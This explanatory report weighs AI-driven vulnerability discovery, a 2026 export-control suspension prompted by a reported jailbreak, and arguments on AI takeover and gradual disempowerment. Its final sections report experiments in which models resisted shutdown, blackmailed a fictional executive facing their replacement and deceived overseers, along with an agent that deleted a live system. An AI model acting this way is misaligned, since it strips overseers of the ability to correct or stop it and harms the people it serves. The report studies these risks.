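The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million worth of model use, so the organizations may have just searched harder. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

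This result supports Anthropic's decision more than it might seem to, because an attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender can often fix a flaw without one. A model that has mainly improved at developing exploits is therefore especially useful to attackers, although defenders also use exploits to confirm that a suspected flaw is real.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

After a month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical. The company said that finding flaws was no longer what held security back, and that the limit was now how fast people could check and repair them. Its later figures for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain, bear this out. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2:

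| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

The reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent without an outside review. Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted fewer fixes. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 of them new since September. Anthropic's two public totals differ, and Garrity had already complained of a similar mismatch in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

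Both totals leave out much of the program. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that when a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs its own software, the ledger does not record the repair. Companies that fix their own code also work faster. Anthropic reported that customers of its security tool, using a weaker model, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Patching is slowest where a few volunteers receive reports from outside, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down.

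The figure of 38,000 overstates how many flaws attackers could exploit. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Curl's maintainers later examined 34 reports from Anthropic, rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. Attackers may have exploited so few because the flaws were of little use to them, or because the flaws were published and repaired before they could use them, which is the program's purpose.

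Reported vulnerabilities have also risen across software as a whole. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the number entered in the standard public catalog in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI-assisted searching. Some of it comes from record-keeping organizations adding old flaws they had missed, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

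Attackers exploit about 1.4% of the recorded flaws. That share has held steady, which is somewhat reassuring, but the same share of a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws, roughly 1,400 instead of 670. The figures for the first half of the year are more reassuring. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much as before. They had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, or 1.3%. But all these figures measure the number of flaws exploited, not the number of victims, and one flaw in a widely used program can matter more than thousands of others.

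### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, had two such flaws, which let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. PHP's developers had noticed signs of the underlying problem in 2024 but put off a repair for fear of breaking other software. According to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026), the security company Calif reported a working attack in August 2026, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause on the same day. Calif's researchers had used AI as well as their own expertise. A researcher at Wiz, another security company that found the problem, said no attacker could have used it before, "at least, not a human one," according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

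The developers and their partners prepared a fix in secret, but word of it leaked on October 20, so they released it a day early, on October 21. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that in those hours Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake, and Chainguard, a software supplier, released repaired versions more than six hours early, which gave attackers a chance to study the repair. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution, and other governments also took some services offline.

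Amazon recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on October 17, four days before the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions soon after it. These totals overstate criminal activity, since about a third of the related traffic that Fastly stored came from tools whose operators had labeled them as defensive. Amazon said attackers were exploiting the flaws broadly, but the successes that researchers had confirmed by late October were on decoy servers, and they knew of hardly any break-ins at real organizations. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reported a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls whose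 control pages were open to the internet.

One technical reason is that modern systems randomize where programs keep their code in memory, so an attack that works in a demonstration often fails on a real server. A security researcher who explained this in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) expected the exploits to improve. Attackers will have plenty of targets, because 73% of PHP installations were running versions that were no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The foundation that maintains PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

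Both sides of the debate can therefore use the episode. AI turned an old weakness that people had thought too hard to exploit into a working attack, which fits the weaponization argument. But the people who did this were defenders, and most of the damage came from the precautions.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Optimists argue that software contains a limited number of serious flaws and that AI lets defenders remove them for good. Ed Skoudis, president of the SANS Technology Institute, a college for security professionals, described the aim in IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers* (2026) as clearing out flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Defenders can also check code before they release it, when no attacker has seen it. Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser with help from Mythos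 Preview, has argued that AI could eventually end zero-days.

People who worry about patching mostly accept that software will be safer in the long run, but they are concerned about the period before that. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects AI to make code harder to exploit than ever, but only after a "critical window of risk". A patch protects users only once they install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw it fixes. Some devices never receive updates. New flaws also keep appearing, because AI assistants now write large amounts of code that no one reviews.

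The two sides disagree mainly about speed, and the figures on it are mixed. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports that customers of the security company Synack took 38 days on average to repair a flaw in 2025, down from 63 the year before. VulnCheck found that, for exploited flaws, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. An organization that patches within 38 days would be ahead of most of these attacks. It would still be too late for the 23% of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of publication, down from 29%.

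So far, the evidence suggests that AI helps defenders more than attackers when the defenders have the staff to act on what it finds. Garrity, who criticizes Glasswing, also thinks defenders gain more. But in 2026 defenders had the strongest models first, while Anthropic withheld those models from the public or blocked hacking requests, so we can't infer from the low number of attacks what would happen if attackers had the same models without restrictions. A head start also helps only if people use it to fix vulnerabilities, and after seven months open-source maintainers had fixed a small share of those Anthropic sent them.

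### The export-control directive of June 12

Anthropic released a public version of its model, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, 2026, with safeguards meant to block hacking. Selected users received Mythos 5, a version without those restrictions. Three days later the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to obtain a license before giving either model to any foreign national, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

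Congress had passed no law on dangerous AI models that Lutnick could apply. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two existing powers the letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations let it require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that something will reach a foreign military-intelligence service, such as China's or Russia's. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), an export-control expert said the department had never before used its power to impose interim controls.

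The letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but did not explain why it had become urgent. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguard that kept Fable 5 from looking for software flaws. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It also said that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them. The government did not publish its order or its evidence, so outsiders could not check either account.

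The license requirement was to last "until further notice". On June 26, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5. Organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure could then use the model again. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, which stayed offline longer. Fable 5 was back on general release by August, when Anthropic loosened its biology filters.

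Export-control specialists doubted that the regulations cover remote access, and customers use these models over the internet without ever receiving a copy. Other critics objected to the procedure. Two days before the order, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but through a process set out in statute, with clear rules and technical evidence. It warned that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release anything. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI regulation, agreed that the government needs to be able to block models in extraordinary cases. But he said in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* that this decision did not meet the standard of a consistent process free of political favor.

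The suspicion of favoritism followed a dispute earlier in the year, in which Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration put the company on a national-security blacklist. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended the June order, writing that some things mattered more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation", a reference to Anthropic's plan to sell shares.

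The order shows that a US administration can act on the weaponization argument within hours under existing law. It also shows that export law is poorly suited to the danger. The rule depended on a user's nationality, so as written it would have left Fable 5 open to an American criminal with the same jailbreak. It stopped such a person only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American.

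## Why a system that out-competes humans might act against them

The control argument does not depend on a human attacker, so its proponents have to explain why a system that people built to be useful would act against them. They have offered three explanations.

The oldest argument, about instrumental goals, is that a capable system with a slightly wrong goal has reason to hold on to its resources and avoid shutdown, almost whatever that goal is. The selection argument is that if the companies and armies that hand the most decisions to AI win, the systems that spread will be the ones least constrained by human checks. The gradual disempowerment argument is that people can lose power without any fight with machines, because institutions that no longer need their labor or consent stop serving them.

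| Argument | How capable AI has to be | Whether AI needs a bad goal |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental goals | Better than the people trying to stop it | Yes, though a small error may be enough |
| Selection | Good enough that delegating to it pays | Not at first, but competition favors harmful behavior later |
| Gradual disempowerment | About as good as people at most work, and cheaper | No |

Refuting one of these arguments may not refute the others. If developers learned to give every system exactly the goals they intended, the argument from instrumental goals would lose its main premise, but institutions could still gradually stop serving people's interests.

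### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is one pursued because it helps achieve other goals, as most people pursue money. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even AI systems with harmless goals could do harm, because advanced systems of any design would share certain tendencies, such as improving themselves, unless their designers took explicit steps to prevent this.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) bases the argument on two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant system might care only about counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. An agent can usually do more to achieve a future goal if it is still running, so it has a reason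 to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because a later version with a different goal would stop pursuing the original one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to keep people away from its off switch because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

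The control argument needs more than these two theses. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. Developers give a system a goal that differs from the one they intended.
2. The system plans ahead to achieve that goal over some length of time.
3. Staying on, keeping the goal and gathering resources all help it to do so.
4. People are in the way, because they could switch the system off or because they need the same resources.
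5. The system is able to get past them.

Only the last premise requires the system to be better than its overseers. A weak system could satisfy the other four and do little damage, because its operators would notice and turn it off.

Orthogonality implies that a very capable system could have a bad goal, but not that developers will produce one, so it does not establish the first premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to fill this gap in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody writes a modern system's goals, and that many different goals could lead to the same training scores, as happened with the agent that learned to go to a spot instead of to a coin. Their main analogy is with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who like calorie-free sweeteners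 and use contraception. They expect a superintelligence to end up with goals that nobody chose, and to use the planet's matter and energy for them.

The philosopher William MacAskill objected that developers, unlike evolution, can test a system many times and retrain it when they dislike the result. He added that a system whose goals are slightly off would not necessarily kill everybody. The analogy with evolution shows that a training process can produce goals different from the ones it selects for, but not how large the difference will be when developers are watching for it. Watching for it helps only if the system's behavior in training reveals its goals.

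Other critics reject the idea that intelligence brings a desire for power. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that people and other animals seek dominance because they evolved in competition with one another, and that machines have no such history. This is a good objection to the idea that machines would have human ambitions, but Bostrom's argument does not rely on that idea. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" for this reason. He remarked that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, but most people file one because not filing would interfere with their other plans.

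In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, treated misaligned AI as a real danger but denied that power-seeking is close to inevitable. He wrote that the pessimists' reasoning assumes a system that single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas models that learn from human writing pick up a mix of humanlike motives. He did not find this entirely reassuring, because the same writing includes stories about machines that rebel, and a model might also take a moral idea to a murderous extreme.

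*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the point about mixed motives more formally. Staying on may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with all of them taken together. An assistant that aims both to finish a report and to follow its user's instructions has a reason to keep running and a reason to stop when the user says so. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the older argument by saying that any goal that takes time to achieve suffers, by definition, from an early shutdown. But it concedes that this is "an incentive, not a prediction", because it gives the direction of the pressure and not its strength. Most cashiers, for example, don't take money from the till, even though they have an incentive to.

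Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make the pressure mathematically precise. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains their reasoning with an agent that can go into a room on its right, go into a room on its left, or shut down. Choosing shutdown closes off every other option. Suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up, and we know so little about its goal that each of the three endings is equally likely to be the best. It will then avoid shutdown two times out of three. If the room on the left led to eight others, and the agent could end up in any of those eight, there would be ten possible endings and it would avoid shutdown nine times out of ten. As a running agent gets more options, shutdown is best for a smaller share of its possible goals.

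The result treats goals as if they were drawn at random, but developers don't choose goals that way, and they can train a system specifically to accept shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* raises the further objection that an agent can avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity, and would try to disempower humanity only if it thought this necessary for staying on. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

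Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also found some truth in the argument but thought it might be of limited use for predicting behavior. Often we can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know what it wants. For example, an army and a research laboratory are useful for different things. This is less of a problem for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. If Tarsney is right, the argument is weak for present systems and gets stronger as systems become able to out-compete people, which is the case its proponents worry about.

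Russell's remedy is to build machines that are unsure what people want. Suppose a machine assigns a 60% chance to its plan being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance to its being worth minus 10. Going ahead without asking has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the machine instead leaves the switch to a user who knows which case is true, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, and the expected value is 6. The machine's own objective therefore favors letting the user turn it off. This advantage shrinks if the user often makes mistakes and disappears once the machine is certain that its plan is good.

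### The selection argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects machines to evolve, whereas Zador and LeCun thought they were safe partly because they had not. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, and AI systems meet all three because companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells.

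Web browsers have also evolved in this sense, and they haven't harmed anyone. The argument therefore depends on which AI systems spread, and Hendrycks thinks the least restrained will. Suppose one company instructs its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The rival's system has more options and will sometimes earn more. Managers who check an AI's work for months and find nothing wrong will stop checking, and later they will give it vaguer tasks, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Competitors who refuse to do the same will lose business. A system that is hard to switch off will stay in use longer than one that is easy to replace, whether or not anybody designed it that way.

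This scenario does not require a failed training run or a machine that plots. Even if some developers made safe systems, less careful developers would still overtake them. Hendrycks also does not expect greater intelligence to solve the problem by making machines moral. That would require reason to be able to discover moral truths, those truths to be good for humans, and the machines to act on them.

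Hendrycks calls the behavior that competition favors "selfish", by which he means anything that helps an AI system spread at people's expense, intentionally or not. This includes doing a job well enough to replace a worker. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, even counts an AI that helps engineers build smarter successors if those successors are harder to understand. Such a broad definition makes it easy to show that competition favors selfish AI, but much of the behavior it covers is ordinary automation. The conclusion that these systems might act against people needs the narrower claim that competition favors systems that deceive people or resist correction.

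### An illustration with delegating firms

How fast this happens depends on how much firms gain by delegating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms that hand most of their decisions to AI start with 1% of an economy's output, and that the ratio of their output to all other firms' output grows by 5% a quarter. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so the delegating firms reach half of output after *n* quarters, where 1.05ⁿ = 99. That gives *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 quarters. If the ratio grows by 20% a quarter instead, it takes about 25 quarters.

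| Growth advantage per quarter | Quarters to reach half of output | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 115.5 |
| 5% | 94 | 23.5 |
| 10% | 48 | 12.1 |
| 20% | 25 | 6.3 |

The change is easy to overlook at first. Even with a 20% advantage, the delegating firms produce only about 8% of output after three years, but they produce 91% after nine and a half years.

The model assumes that the advantage never changes, that no firm switches from one group to the other, and that customers and governments do nothing. Imitation would speed the process up, since firms can copy a successful rival much faster than the rival can drive them out of business. A shrinking supply of tasks worth delegating would slow it down. The model also measures only output, so it can't show that the AI systems running half the economy would do anything harmful.

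A law could change the starting share or the growth advantage, and the advantage matters much more. At a 20% advantage, holding the delegating firms to 0.1% of output at the start instead of 1% would delay the halfway point by about 13 quarters. Cutting the advantage from 20% to 5% would delay it by about 69 quarters. Liability could reduce the advantage by making firms pay for harm that their AI systems cause. If liability took an eighth off the delegating firms' output each quarter, the 20% advantage would fall to 5%, and taking off a sixth would eliminate it. A rule that people must approve certain decisions would limit how much any firm could delegate. Either kind of law would apply only to firms within its jurisdiction, and competitors abroad would keep the full advantage.

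### Whether people can select for obedience

Hendrycks gives two reasons to doubt that people can select for obedience in AI systems as breeders do in dogs. First, training rewards a system for appearing obedient, so one that hides its faults well can score as highly as one that has none. Second, companies trying to keep up with rivals have less freedom than breeders, because competition dictates which systems they choose.

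The second reply works only if obedience is a competitive disadvantage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is usually an advantage, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which was cautious, leads the industry. Uber, whose safety culture was lax, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its license. Where companies have neglected safety to compete, as they did with steamboats and meatpacking, governments stopped them by making them bear the costs of poor safety.

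Cars are a favorable case, because a crash is public and investigators can usually trace its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that things went worse with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and where market pressure and regulators both did less. They also leave out military AI, where Hendrycks's argument is most persuasive. He imagines commanders who believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, while holding back means certain defeat. They might accept that risk, and no regulator has the authority over both sides to stop them. The selection argument therefore seems weakest for products whose failures customers can see, and strongest for warfare and harms that are hard to trace.

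### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also starts from competition between firms, but focuses on what happens to institutions. It argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well at present partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't work without people. Nobody has seen how they would act if they didn't need people.

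Companies, states and ideologies depend on people, which limits how far they can act against human interests. These limits would weaken if AI took over the work, the taxpaying, the policing and much of the spread of ideas. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labor, so companies have to make things that workers want and can afford. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even a dictator some reason to keep the population educated and the army content. Police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Ideologies that ruin their followers tend to die out along with the communities that hold them.

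Four conditions must hold for this to end in disaster: AI becomes competitive with people at nearly all kinds of work, those who keep humans involved lose out to those who don't, the way institutions treat people depends mainly on whether they need them, and no institution can make up for another's failure. Kulveit and colleagues support the last condition with the example of a government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. The income would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

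They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than now but have little say in where the economy or the government is going. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food and shelter in a booming economy because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Both could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so better methods of aligning individual systems would not prevent either.

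The best historical evidence that governments answer to people partly because they need them comes from states funded by oil, which are often less accountable to their citizens because they don't have to tax them. This evidence is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can evidently outlast some of the dependence that helped to create them. Norway still needs its citizens' work, though, so its example doesn't show how long those institutions would last if the state didn't need its citizens at all.

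*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. If automated systems disrupted the food supply beyond repair, people would have lost control of something vital, even though no AI had taken charge of it. Systems far below superintelligence could do that. However, the definition is so broad that, by the paper's own account, losses of this kind have been possible for a long time. The argument does more to widen the range of dangers than to show that any one of them is catastrophic.

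#### Trade with a stronger party

Economists have a standard reason to think people could do well even beside machines that are better at everything. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade if each concentrates on the work for which it gives up less other output than its partner would. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or make 50 repairs in an hour, and a person can write one report or make two repairs. For each repair, the AI system gives up two reports, while the person gives up only half a report. If the system's hours are limited, its owner can gain by paying the person to do repairs.

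But an owner can run more copies of an AI system. If each copy costs a dollar an hour and competition pushes prices down to that cost, a report sells for one cent and a repair for two. The person then earns four cents an hour, which buys four reports in the time they would have needed to write one. Comparative advantage guarantees that the person is better off trading than not trading, but it doesn't guarantee a wage they can live on. Four cents will not buy lunch if the price of food depends on land and energy that AI companies also want.

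It also assumes that the stronger party would rather trade with the weaker one than take what it has. Hendrycks doubts that this would last if AI systems acted in their own interest, because cooperation is worthwhile only while each side has something to offer. He notes that people cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens. Property law could protect the weaker party, as long as the people who depend on it still have some influence over the state that enforces it.

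#### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that society in these scenarios slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that a sociological account would include the pressures that work against a trend as well as those that reinforce it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and countries respond differently. He expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause upheaval before the technology itself does, with results that nobody can predict by extrapolating from trends.

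Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They expect companies that profit from replacing workers to spend some of the money on shaping laws and opinion, and AI surveillance to make protest harder. Many people would surely object, as Jedlička says, but strikes, tax revolts and mutinies all work by withdrawing something the other side needs. If the theory is right, resistance would have a good chance early on and a poor one later, so the outcome would depend on how soon people recognize what is happening. Kulveit and colleagues worry that rapid growth and rising incomes would hide it.

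### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view of AI behind all three arguments. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades and remained tools. They accept that AI systems will probably become more capable without limit, but deny that capability automatically brings power. In their view, a system has power only if people connect it to bank accounts, factories and networks. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will get power somehow, so they concentrate on giving it safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on withholding power through audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes.

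Narayanan and Kapoor expect to have time for this because organizations change slowly. Factory owners had electricity for nearly 40 years before it showed up clearly in productivity figures, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are old, and AI has become far more capable since. This weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because Narayanan and Kapoor say the delay comes from adoption and would remain even if research advanced arbitrarily fast. Quick adoption in hospitals, courts or power grids would therefore count against their argument, but a high test score would not.

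Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about work. As AI takes over tasks, they expect people to spend more of their time specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them, just as factory workers went from making things by hand to overseeing machines. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise them effectively. The disagreement is partly about whether people using AI tools can keep up with AI systems working alone. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more for safety, because a system that could persuade its supervisors to do almost anything would be hard to keep away from power.

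The essay presents its scenario as the median outcome and does not claim to predict what would follow. A government might reasonably prepare for something much less likely than the median.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would be sent back for repair long before anyone let it run a factory. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. One objection is that a deceptive system would behave well until it had enough power to stop doing so. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to help catch it. Whether that is enough depends on how reliably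 developers can distinguish a safe system from one that behaves well only when observed.

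## What tests and incidents show about loss of control

People could confirm a complete loss of control over an AI system only after it had happened, when it might be too late to act. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the main difficulty in studying the subject. Researchers therefore look for parts of the problem that can appear earlier. They test whether a model pursues something its operators did not ask for, gathers access it doesn't need, hides what it has done or interferes with being switched off. Each result is evidence about one premise of the argument that a capable system might act against people, so no single result can establish the whole argument.

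### Degrees of loss of control

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that existing definitions of loss of control differed on how capable the AI would have to be and whether people could ever regain control. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on scales of severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). From these they derived three degrees of loss of control.

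| Degree | Harm | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, too little to count as a national-level event in US risk assessments | Relatively easy |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible |
| Strict loss of control | As severe as possible, such as human extinction | Impossible |

Stix and colleagues say the boundaries are inexact. The scale ranks events by their outcome, so an agent that broke out of a laboratory and did little damage would count as a deviation, just as a chatbot that deleted someone's files would. Under Chin and colleagues' broader definition, both would count as a partial loss of control.

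Until the summer of 2026, all the real incidents were minor. In June, *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reported that nobody had confirmed a loss of control, although an observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had documented hundreds of lesser incidents. Its main example was a coding agent at Amazon Web Services. In December 2025 someone gave the agent a routine bug to fix, and without having to escape containment, it deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

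### Predicting failures before they happen

Huang and colleagues tried to combine the separate warning signs into one score. They borrow from criminology and assume that serious harm needs a motive, the ability to act on it and weak supervision. Their three factors are misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, which they divide into 13 aspects and measure with 29 sets of tasks. They multiply the three factor scores, so a low score on one factor keeps the total low. For example, invented scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 give a total of 0.04. If the monitoring evasion score rises to 0.4, the total rises to 0.16, even though the model's motive and capability scores haven't changed.

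The test of the score used 20 simulated scenarios with 20 variations each, 400 cases in all. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed the harmful task and a second AI system, reading the record afterwards, failed to detect this. Across 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84. With so few models, that figure is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. For individual models on individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

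This is decent evidence that simple tests can predict behavior in more elaborate ones. It is much weaker evidence about real loss of control, because the same team built the scenarios from the same 13 aspects that make up the score. The monitor was also GPT-4.1, an old model that a company would be unlikely to rely on now. Ability alone did not explain the failures, which may be the most useful finding. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, mainly because it was less prone to evade the monitor.

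### Experiments on shutdown and blackmail

In 2025, Palisade Research, an American non-profit, ran the best-known shutdown experiment. The researchers gave models easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for another problem. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers also instructed o3 to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

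Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, repeated the experiment and offered a less alarming explanation, which was that the model had been told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing them. When they stated plainly that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later tested more models and found that some, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when instructed not to.

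Both results roughly fit the theory of instrumental goals, since a model trained to finish tasks may treat a shutdown as an obstacle. But if a clearer instruction removes the behavior, that model's tendency to avoid shutdown is weak, and the operator can counter it.

In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies access to the email of a fictional firm. In one version, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Huang and colleagues note that models did such things even after acknowledging that doing so was unethical. They also cite Apollo Research, the organization behind the three-degree scale, which found that several models deceived their overseers in tests that gave them a reason to,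 and often kept up the deception when questioned.

Critics say these set-ups produce the behavior they are meant to detect. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to protect its position, and in a real office a model would rarely find both a threat to its position and material for blackmail in the same inbox. A group at Britain's AISI compared the research to the 1970s studies of whether apes could learn language, in which enthusiasts relied on striking anecdotes, ran too few control conditions and described animals in human terms.

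A model may also recognize a test. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably being tested. This suggests that the model was not just playing along with an obvious fiction, and that recognizable tests may understate what a model would do elsewhere. Still, the 96% rate comes from one contrived dilemma, and we can't infer a rate for ordinary use from it.

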